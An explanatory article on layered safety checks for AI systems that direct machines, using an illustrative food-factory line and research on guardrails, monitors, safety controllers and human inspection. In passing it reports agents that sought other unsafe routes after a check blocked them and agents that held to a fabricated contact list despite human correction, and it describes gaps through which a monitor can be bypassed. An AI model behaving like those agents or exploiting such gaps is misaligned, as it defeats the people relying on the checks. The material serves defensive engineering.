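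The last physical gate has to come while the evidence still exists. A probe in a hot portion measures the temperature at its centre, but once the meal has been chilled, its temperature can't be used to tell whether it was cooked properly. The gate before dispatch can check that the meal is cold and that its probe record exists, but it can't test the cooking directly.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a similar combination for chains of software agents: format and range checks at each handoff, a comparison of the final output with the original task, and saved states to which the system can return. Designers can also put extra effort into the weakest point. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated which agent in a chain lost the most quality, not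 counting errors it had inherited. Retrieving extra evidence for that agent raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and increased the amount of text by 16%. Their tasks were question-answering, so the figures won't carry over to an oven, but the method of looking for the largest local loss might.

Delay matters mainly when a check takes longer than the gap between items. Trays arrive every three seconds and the probe takes five, so the line needs two probes working side by side. If even that is too slow or too expensive, the factory could probe one tray in twenty. It would then miss most isolated errors, such as a single misread portion, because 19 out of 20 trays are not probed. Sampling protects reasonably well against a lasting fault such as a failed heating element, which affects every tray, because a probe would test one of those trays within a minute. If the factory releases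 each group of trays only after the next probe reading passes, it will hold back most of the trays cooked with the failed element.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

On the illustrative line, the probe and the gate before the oven each miss 10% of undercooking errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1% of these errors (10% of 10%). With 12 wrong programs an hour, an undercooked portion gets past both about once every eight hours.

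Now suppose a fifth of each gate's misses come from a cause that makes both gates miss. A folded portion could do this if the thickness sensor and the probe both test its thin middle and miss the raw fold at the edge.

The shared cause makes both gates miss the same 2% of errors. Each gate also misses another 8% independently, and these misses coincide on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of errors. The total is about 2.6%, so an undercooked portion now gets through about every three hours. Reliability engineers call this effect a common-cause failure, and the fraction of a gate's misses that come from the shared cause the *beta factor*.

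A third gate with the same weakness would reduce total misses only from 2.6% to about 2.1%. The misses that the gates don't share would shrink to 0.05%, but the shared 2% would remain. Halving the shared fraction, perhaps by probing each portion at its thickest point, would bring the total down to 1.8% with just two gates.

Checks can fail together even when they share no fault, because some items are harder to check than others. Suppose half the wrong portions are easy to spot and each check misses 2% of them, while the other half are difficult and each check misses 18%. Each check then misses 10% on average. Even if the checks are independent on every portion, both miss about 1.6% of the wrong ones, rather than the 1% expected from multiplying their average miss rates, because their misses are concentrated in the difficult half.

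Singh and Pawar's gates show how large the effect can be. If the three gates had missed errors independently, about 10.6% of errors would have got past all three. The actual figure was 23.1%. Of the 85 or so errors that got past the first gate, the other two caught about five. Some of those errors had changed form by the time they reached the later gates. But all three gates were also the same program, so a figure in a format that the first gate could not match probably got past the others for the same reason.

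### Knight and Leveson's experiment

One way to seek independence is *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, two correct versions out of three will outvote a faulty one.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program contain different mistakes. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Knight and Leveson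 rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level.

The programmers had not copied from each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes their shared failures to common design strategies, similar reasoning, and ambiguities that people interpret in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later analysis of the faults traced most of the coinciding failures to a few kinds of mistake.

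If the ready-meal line's specification doesn't define where to measure thickness, two careful teams may both use the average, and both programs will then pass a folded portion. A PLC program and the checker written for it can likewise contain the same mistaken assumption.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of the critics had misdescribed it. They had concluded only that engineers should use the method with care and allow for dependent errors when they calculate its reliability. The experiment used a single program and a single specification, so it can't establish how large the effect is elsewhere. Later work by Hatton, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also describes, found that even when failures aren't independent, several versions may still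 be usefully more reliable than one. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which one gate missed 10% of errors and two imperfectly independent gates missed 2.6%.

The question has come back because language models write programs so cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. A factory can now get a dozen versions of a control program in a morning. But if one model writes all twelve, they may be more like one programmer's repeated attempts at the same program than the work of 27 separate programmers.

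### Models that review models

The simplest check is to ask a model whether its own answer is right. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six openly available models that answer questions about medical images. Each model reviewed the image, the question and a proposed answer in a fresh session, with no memory of having produced the answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

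Some of this was general leniency, so Jin and colleagues also had each model judge every other model's wrong answers. After adjusting for each model's leniency and how convincing its errors were, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced that answer itself.

Hiding the proposed answer is only a partial remedy. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier mistake, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. A narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model name one visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, and then look for that feature without knowing which answer it supported. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

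The finding comes from fairly small models tested on medical images, so it may not apply fully to chicken portions. Still, it suggests that a second check on a portion should be much simpler than the first. Asking the vision model again whether the portion is 20 mm thick will often produce the same error. A light beam across the belt at a height of 25 mm only detects whether the portion interrupts it, and it would also catch many folded portions.

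Dastidar found a similar pattern in spreadsheets. The check rescued six tasks when a small, specially trained model did the comparison, and two when the large model that had written the spreadsheets did it. Dastidar ran each arrangement only once and did not try a different large model as the checker, so the better result may have come from the special training.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

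The mixed pair may have done better because the other model was a better reviewer, rather than because the two models differed. Two reviews by the other model alone did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the small gap could be chance. A cheaper model from a third developer did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The mixed pair's misses also weren't independent. If they had been, the two individual scores imply that the pair would have found about 64% of the planted errors. Song's study is a single-author preprint, and a program that nobody had audited by hand decided which findings matched a planted error, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

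Singh and Pawar's data support the same conclusion. They asked several models to spot altered figures without access to the correct ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 27.5% of the errors, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from a Chinese developer, missed 24.3%. If those misses were independent, about 6.7% of the errors would have escaped both models, but 13.0% did. Difficult cases probably explain the overlap again, since a cost that is 15% too high looks ordinary to any model that can judge it only by plausibility.

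Voting has the same problem. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model wrote the same formal specification 30 times. Eight attempts shared one mistake and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the mistake. To address this, the researchers had the model write each specification in two formal languages with very different structures, and accepted it only if a separate program could prove the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming problems and 42.9% on another. Using different models for the vote may also help, but not necessarily enough. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer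 about 60% of the time.

### Making checks differ

In all of these cases, two checks did better when they relied on different evidence. A second camera beside the first would double the number of readings on the ready-meal line, but steam or poor light could cause errors in both at once. A probe measures heat, so neither affects it. Different evidence doesn't give complete protection, as the folded portion shows, so an engineer should ask what single fault or mistaken belief would get past both checks in each pair.

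Records are easy to overlook when keeping checks independent. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025 in which four AI agents were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file then took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it was not real. The agents came from several companies, so using different models did not prevent the error. Similarly, if an oven records a tray as "cooked" because it ran its program, a gate before dispatch that relies on that record has no new evidence about the chicken, so the record has to come from the probe instead.

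If the factory has set the safe centre temperature too low, every check against that temperature can pass undercooked food, including a check by a person with a hand-held thermometer.

Engineers can measure how often two checks fail together by sending portions that are known to be wrong through both. If each check misses 10% of 1,000 such portions, both will miss about 10 of the same portions if the checks are independent, and about 26 if a fifth of their misses share a cause, which is a large enough difference to notice. This test becomes impractical for very reliable checks. If each check misses 1 in 1,000, independent checks would both miss one in a million, and confirming that rate would take several million wrong portions. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, makes this argument about separately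 written programs. It concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to take it for granted.

An engineer who can't measure what fraction of the misses share a cause can assume an unfavourable one. If half of the misses have a common cause and each gate misses 10% of errors, about 5.3% of errors will get past both. The second gate then removes only about half of the errors that got past the first, and the people running the factory can decide whether that is enough before they rely on the pair.

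## Automated checks between an AI system and the machine it directs

Checks can differ in when they run as well as what they measure, and some mistakes can only be detected late. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the people there and bring water to anyone who needs it. Before the robot moves, a program can compare its plan with the instruction and detect whether the plan leaves out the water. Detecting that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building. A check for whether the robot is driving too fast for a dim corridor can only run while it is driving.

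Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single check, however good, can cover all three problems. Under their argument, one piece of software could still handle all three if it handled each at a different time.

These checks catch different errors, so their miss rates don't multiply the way they can when two checks look for the same error. If each of three checks succeeds 99% of the time, all three may succeed at once only 97% of the time, the worst case, in which no two ever fail together.

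The table lists the usual checks in the order they are applied to an output. It is based on the assumption that a language model also plans the packing robot's movements on the example line.

| Check | When it runs | A fault it catches (illustrative line) | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range limits | When the message arrives | A thickness of 300 mm | A 30 mm portion measured as 20 mm |
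| Rules for the whole plan | Before the first step | Sealing a tray before the probe reading | A tray that slips from the gripper |
| Simulation | Before the first step | An arm path that crosses the oven door | A tray heavier than the simulated one |
| Run-time monitor | While the machine acts | An oven cooling during a program | A wrong allergen label, if no sensor reads labels |
| Safety-rated controller | Whenever the machine has power | A hand through the light curtain | An undercooked portion |

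### Format and range limits

The simplest check rejects a message with a missing field, an unexpected unit or a value outside its limits. It takes almost no time and always gives the same result for the same message. It doesn't catch values that are acceptable individually but not in combination, such as an instruction to cook pork at 225 °C for six hours.

Limits on totals and combinations close some of these gaps, but someone has to set them. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, describe a physics laboratory where an AI agent writes the code that controls trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields). A filter between the agent and the equipment stores limits on each device's settings, such as frequency, power and voltage. It rejected ordinary commands that went over a limit, even when a script passed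 the limit gradually over many loops. But when several channels feed one laser beam, the filter limits their combined power only if the operator has set a limit for the total.

A list of limits also needs a rule for anything that is not on it. Wang and colleagues write that the filter blocks scripts that use unlisted devices and passes those scripts to a person, but in their summary of the test results, unlisted channels are among the things that get through. A factory should choose a rule before connecting any equipment, and blocking is the safer default.

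### Checking a plan against rules

A plan can keep every value within limits and still be dangerous because of the order of its steps or where they happen. Engineers can write rules against such plans in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about time such as "never", "always" and "not until". A program can then step through a plan and find any point where the plan breaks a rule.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a system called RoboGuard that writes these rules to suit the robot's surroundings:

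1. Engineers supply general rules in ordinary language, such as not harming anyone, and a list of the actions the robot can perform.
2. The robot supplies a map of the places, objects and people it has found so far.
3. A language model applies the general rules to the map and writes specific ones in temporal logic. This model never receives the user's request, so the wording of the request can't influence the rules.
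4. An ordinary program compares the robot's plan with the specific rules. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies them.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three simulated settings. Under the most effective prepared attack on its planner, the robot carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. All the safe tasks still went ahead. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

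The comparison in step 4 is mathematically sound, so the failures came from rules the language model had omitted or written wrongly. Some cases, for example, required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one test the map was empty at first, and RoboGuard added a rule against hitting a person only after the robot had found one. It adds no such rule for a person the robot's sensors never detect.

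Translating ordinary language into formal rules is a common weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8–34.2% of descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language.

### SafeGate's gate and task contracts

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system for household robots that leaves less of the rule-writing to the language model. The model checks the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving, each for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational (the robot can't do the task safely) and consequential (the task leaves a danger behind). SafeGate then matches each hazard to a human-written template that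 lists the conditions for preventing it.

A fixed set of rules turns the result into one of three decisions. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard has no prevention. It defers, usually by asking the user a question, if important information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise it authorises the command and compiles the conditions into a contract for that one task. The contract has three kinds of condition, shown here with invented examples:

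- An *invariant* must hold throughout, such as staying a metre away from any child while carrying hot soup.
- A *guard* must hold before a particular action, such as having the lid on before lifting the pan.
- An *abort condition* must never occur, such as the pan tipping.

Before the robot moves, SafeGate works out the state each step of the plan should produce and checks that state against these conditions. It rejects the task if several attempts to repair the plan fail.

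Obi and colleagues compared the gate with four alternatives on 230 commands they had written and labelled. Two were language models that judged each command from a single prompt, and the others were RoboGuard and SELP, which checks plans against constraints.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 28.3% |
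| GPT-4o | 0% | 51.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 12.0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26.0% | 85.5% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39.0% | 74.7% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate's first two figures are a good combination, since people would soon get annoyed with a gate that blocked half of all safe commands and switch it off. But the test had only 100 clearly unsafe commands, so the result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3% on such commands. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, shown in the last column. The right response to these is a question, for example when the command is to take a bottle with unknown contents to somebody in bed, but SafeGate gave a definite answer to more than two-thirds of them.

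RoboGuard's 39% is consistent with the 2.3% in its own tests. Its general rules covered privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas, which fit the behaviours that Ravichandran and colleagues tested. Many of Obi and colleagues' commands were instead dangerous because of missing information or because of what the robot would leave behind. Obi and colleagues also ran 30 simulated household scenes, in which SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard allowed 28. All 30 tasks were hazardous, so a gate that blocked everything would also have scored perfectly. Their real-robot results are only descriptive.

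After a check blocks a plan, the AI system may try another unsafe one. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a check stopped 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Explaining the rejection may help. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, give the planner the reasoning behind each refusal, for example that the pot is metal, the microwave is on and metal can spark. In their household tests, the planner needed an average of 1.1 corrections, took no hazardous actions and met 77.3% of its goals. The logic is exact, but it relies on vision models to identify which pot is metal, so the check can still be wrong if they misidentify it.

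Dantas and colleagues rated seven of the nine main claims in their review at the lowest level of certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies. A factory would be unwise to copy any of these percentages into its safety case.

### Trying the output in simulation

It can be hard to tell what a program will do by reading it, so Wang and colleagues run each of the agent's scripts in a simulator first. Software models replace the real devices, and the simulator records every operation the script would have performed. The filter compares this record with the limits. The agent can write code in almost any style because the filter checks what the code would do to the hardware.

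Wang and colleagues tested the system with 1,932 scripts. These included 631 realistic calibration scripts, and the filter approved all 631, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.5% if everyday work resembles those scripts.

The simulator models the commands but not the atoms, so a script can pass and still produce a meaningless measurement. It also doesn't reproduce every feature of every device. Its most awkward limitation is that it can't fully test scripts that react to measurements. The simulated light detector always returns zero, so if a script does one thing in the dark and another in the light, the simulator follows only one branch. Each measurement with two outcomes can double the number of routes through a script, so ten measurements can produce 1,024 routes. Wang and colleagues therefore limit automatic approval to scripts whose operations don't depend on measurements.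 A screening program looks for the usual forms of measurement-dependent code, but unusual forms can get past it.

The same thing could happen on the ready-meal line. If the packing program slows down for trays over 500 g and the simulated scale always returns 400 g, the simulation never tests the slow movement.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the real machine. The test can also be wrong. In one analysis the paper cites, about a quarter of the failed attempts involved a success condition that was missing from the robot's instruction or contradicted it. Where experiments on the real equipment aren't allowed, as with much PLC code, a model of the equipment may still be the best test available.

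### Binding an approval to its content

An approval is useful only if the machine runs exactly what the check examined. Suppose a checker approves a forty-minute oven program, and the AI system then changes the time to fourteen minutes. If the checker recorded only that "program 12" had passed, the oven would accept the new version.

In the trapped-ion laboratory, a call reaches the hardware only if it has a matching token, a digital pass for one call with specific contents. If the agent changes the contents, the token no longer matches. Software can check for such a match with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole text that almost certainly changes if even one character does.

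Each token the automatic check issues works only once, because repeating a harmless command can do harm. A robot that places a tray correctly may crush it by placing another in the same spot. A person can issue a token for repeated use, and the operator can revoke it.

An approval can go out of date even when the content stays the same. Wang and colleagues' filter stores scripts that have passed and issues a new token for an identical script without simulating it again. If the operator tightens a limit, the old script can still run until the operator cancels its stored approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accepted this because simulating every script again after each change would take too long during routine tuning. A factory that seldom changes its limits could calculate the hash from the script and the limits together, so that any change to the limits cancels the earlier approvals. On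 the ready-meal line, the approval should also cover the tray number.

The token protects only the route that requires it. In Wang and colleagues' system, scanning a folder of scripts can run a file before the filter has reviewed it. They have left this route open for now to keep the agent efficient. They handled the small oven that supplies atoms to the trap more simply, by not connecting the agent to it.

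### Judging the result from a camera

Once the machine starts to move, a monitor can compare what happens with what should happen. SafeGate's monitor checks the contract before and after every action, and if it finds a violation, it halts the robot and refuses all further actions. In one household study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, run-time monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%.

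A monitor has to establish what happened, and many robot developers now do this by giving a vision-language model a video of the attempt and asking whether the task succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. It scored them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector recognises. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

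One of the specialised detectors shows why the balanced figure is necessary. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set where about 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. None of the five specialised detectors did better overall than the general model it was built from.

The detectors did well when success depended on which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. On one such assembly task, no detector scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and found that it tended to default to success when the pictures were unclear. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

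A majority vote of the best three detectors raised the score by only 0.02, and scored only 0.55 on assembly. Showing the model a close-up of the important area added 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The panel did not include the largest models of 2026, which may do better.

Suppose a detector on the illustrative line recognises 77% of failures and 77% of successes, and 12 of the 1,200 trays an hour have a bad seal. Each hour it would catch about nine bad trays, miss about three and wrongly flag about 273 good ones. A pressure test of the seal would probably do much better. FailBench gave the detectors only pictures and the instruction, although four of the collections had also recorded force or sound.

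### Simplex: a monitor with a simpler fallback

A check helps little if it detects a problem too late for the machine to avoid the harm. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complicated controller with a simple, well-tested one. The complicated controller runs the machine as long as the simple one could still take over safely.

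At each check, the monitor accepts the complicated controller's command only if the simple controller could keep the machine safe starting from every condition the machine could reach before the next check. Otherwise, the monitor hands control to the simple controller.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and its simple controller only brakes, at 1.5 m/s² (illustrative figures). Braking from top speed takes v²/2a = 1.5²/3 = 0.75 m. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the robot can travel another 0.15 m before the next check. The monitor must therefore switch to braking when an obstacle is 0.9 m ahead, plus an allowance for sensor error and brake delay.

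Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its backup used control laws from the older 747. When an AI system is the complicated controller, engineers only have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work, which is a much smaller job than proving that the AI's commands are good.

The monitor relies on sensors, so an obstacle they miss will not trigger the switch. R is also hard to calculate around people, who may step in front of a robot that has just passed the check. If engineers make R very cautious for this reason, the robot will brake much of the time.

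### A controller that the AI cannot override

A machine that could injure someone usually has a *safety-rated controller*, a PLC or relay designed so that most of its own faults stop the machine. It reads simple devices such as door switches, light curtains and emergency-stop buttons, and it can cut power to the motors. The AI system can request a movement, but the motors run only while the safety controller allows it.

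This arrangement depends on keeping the safety controller separate from the AI system. If the AI system can edit the controller's program or raise its speed limit, it can override the controller. The controller also protects only against what its devices measure, so it will not respond to raw chicken in a sealed tray.

Standards grade safety functions like this one partly by how often they may fail dangerously, meaning that they would not work when needed. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery, uses *performance levels* from a to e. IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, uses *safety integrity levels* (SILs) from 1 to 4. The table shows the performance levels and the roughly corresponding SILs.

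| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The weaker end of level d corresponds to one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous use. These rates mainly describe random hardware faults, such as a contact that welds shut. For mistakes in design and software, the standards set requirements on how engineers develop and test the system, so a low failure rate alone isn't enough to qualify for a level.

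### Why a detector's error rate is different

An engineer can't look up a learned detector's error rate in that table, because that rate is per decision and the table's rates are per hour. Converting one into the other requires information that the error rate doesn't contain.

A detector's error rate per image does not determine how often it misses a person entirely, because that also depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose a camera system looks for people ten times a second and misses 1 in 1,000 images that contain a person (illustrative figures). Somebody walking towards the robot is in view for one second, or ten images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 10⁻³⁰. If the misses depend entirely on the person, perhaps because dark clothes blend into the floor, the system misses 1 person in 1,000 in all ten images.

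The engineer also has to know how often people approach. If ten people an hour walk towards the robot and the detector misses 1 in 1,000 completely, it fails once every 100 hours, or 10⁻² per hour. That is 10,000 times the highest rate that level d allows.

Even this figure would hold only while conditions stay the same. A learned detector makes its mistakes on particular kinds of image, so new uniforms or a low winter sun can suddenly change its error rate. IEC 61508's measure of failures per demand doesn't apply to a detector in constant use, because it covers only functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year.

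ISO and the IEC are developing a technical specification for this problem, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. All three parts were still drafts in 2025, and ISO's catalogue shows whether any have since been published. The specification follows a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which describes the difficulties and possible methods but sets no requirements. The report distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that can't affect one because engineers have kept the two sufficiently separate. A separate safety controller is meant to provide that separation, so that the safety of people near the machine does not depend on the AI system's error rate.

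### What a slow check costs

Every check between detecting a person and stopping the machine gives that person more time to reach it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety devices, assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s. In its basic form, the minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard is:

S = K × T + C

- K is the speed at which the person approaches.
- T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped.
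- C is an allowance for how far somebody can reach past the sensor before it detects them.

An extra 0.3 s of checking adds 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m to the distance. If the machine previously needed 0.5 s to stop, K × T grows from 0.80 m to 1.28 m. If the robot is also moving towards the person at 1 m/s, the extra 0.3 s adds 2.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 m. A factory without that much floor space has to slow the robot down.

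The calculation has to use the longest time the check can take, which is a particular problem for language models because their response times vary. Slow checks should therefore run before the movement starts, when a delay only slows production. The light curtain's signal should go straight to the safety controller without waiting for these checks.

### When stopping is not the safe state

SafeGate's monitor always halts. This suits a robot carrying a towel, but it could leave one holding a hot pan over somebody's lap.

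Half-cooked chicken is a similar case. If the oven on the illustrative line shuts down in the middle of a program, the portions stay warm enough for bacteria to grow. Restarting the program later doesn't fix this, because engineers validated it for continuous heating. The safe state depends on which fault has occurred. If only the vision model has failed, it is better for the oven's own simple controller to finish the longest validated program than to shut down. Portions already in the oven have passed the thickness gate, so this should cook them all through, though it will overcook the thin ones. The temperature probe can then confirm that they are cooked. If there is smoke in the oven, however, the heat has to go off and the factory must throw the batch away.

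Cutting a drone's motors in flight is unsafe because the drone falls on whatever is below. It can instead hover until the battery runs down, fly home if it can still determine its position, or land if the ground is clear, but all of these take power. If landing takes two minutes, the monitor must switch to the fallback while the battery still has more than two minutes of charge, so in Simplex terms the battery level is part of R.

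In the trapped-ion laboratory, Wang and colleagues treat switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions as a hazardous command and require a person to approve it. Switching it off loses all the ions, and the operators have to load the trap again.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest steps between full operation and a complete stop. As conditions get worse, the machine would be allowed fewer kinds of action and less time before the next check, or a person would take over. For a warehouse robot in poor light, driving at half speed may be safer than stopping in an aisle where a forklift driver doesn't expect it.

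## What human checks catch and when to use them

A person checking an automated factory line can approve an output before the receiving machine acts on it, watch while the machine acts, judge cases that an automatic check has flagged, or investigate after something has gone wrong. People often call all four jobs "human oversight", but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

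| Job | Suits people (illustrative line) | Doesn't suit people |
|---|---|---|
| Approving before action | A new cook program, once a month | Every tray, one every three seconds |
| Watching during action | A cold store that warms over an hour | A robot arm that moves in half a second |
| Judging flagged cases | A few flags an hour, many of them real | Dozens of flags an hour, nearly all false |
| Investigating afterwards | An undercooked portion with a full record | A portion with no record of its cooking |

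People are too slow for some of these jobs. If someone takes one second to notice an obstacle and press a button, a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 1.5 m before it starts braking and another 0.75 m before it stops. Having a person approve every tray is also impractical. At 1,200 trays an hour, each hour's trays would take 20 hours to check at one minute each, and 100 minutes even at five seconds each.

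Other jobs are slow enough for a person to check but too dull to hold their attention. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) points out that when a machine takes over the search for defects, the inspector becomes a passive supervisor, and lapses of attention may get worse. The paper also cites a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection.

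### How much inspectors miss

Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes an experiment for the US nuclear weapons programme in which 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. At that false-alarm rate, the ready-meal line would throw away about 420 good trays an hour.

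These people's work included inspecting weapons parts, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. See and colleagues put the usual error rate for complex inspection at 20–30% and say that only very simple accept-or-reject tasks get down to about 1 in 1,000. They add that engineers who write inspection procedures often assume the inspector will always be right.

Inspectors do even worse when faults are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people in a laboratory missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

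*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches by players of a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less at stake than a food inspector, so the exact figures may not carry over. But on a line where one tray in 1,000 is wrong, the faults would be in the rarer group.

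Boredom may explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person's mind had just been wandering. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The study relied on people's own reports of their attention, and a target in 10% of displays is still common by factory standards. If this explanation is right, shorter turns at the screen should help more than telling inspectors to look harder.

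Haste may also play a part, since people who can take back their last answer catch some of their own misses.

Researchers have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not remove it, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Mixing in known targets works better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search 250 displays, of which 10% contained a target. In one version, the researchers added 50 displays with a target and told the students after each one whether they had found it. The students then found more of the real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. An earlier experiment that used bursts of frequent targets did raise false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict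 low prevalence visual search performance*.

Airports in many countries do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. A food factory could add known-bad trays to those a reviewer examines, if it can reliably retrieve every one before dispatch. The faults in these trays also have to resemble the faults that matter. Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how often the added targets matched the real one, so practice on torn seals will probably not help a reviewer notice a wrong allergen label.

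### Undue trust in the machine

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may simply accept it because of *automation bias*, which is undue trust in a machine's suggestions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The measured size of the effect varies a good deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. People switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 3.9% of cases in one group and 9.0% in the other. The experiment could not measure problems that people missed because the machine didn't flag them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected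 fewer of the wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. A factory should therefore make rejecting a tray as easy as approving it.

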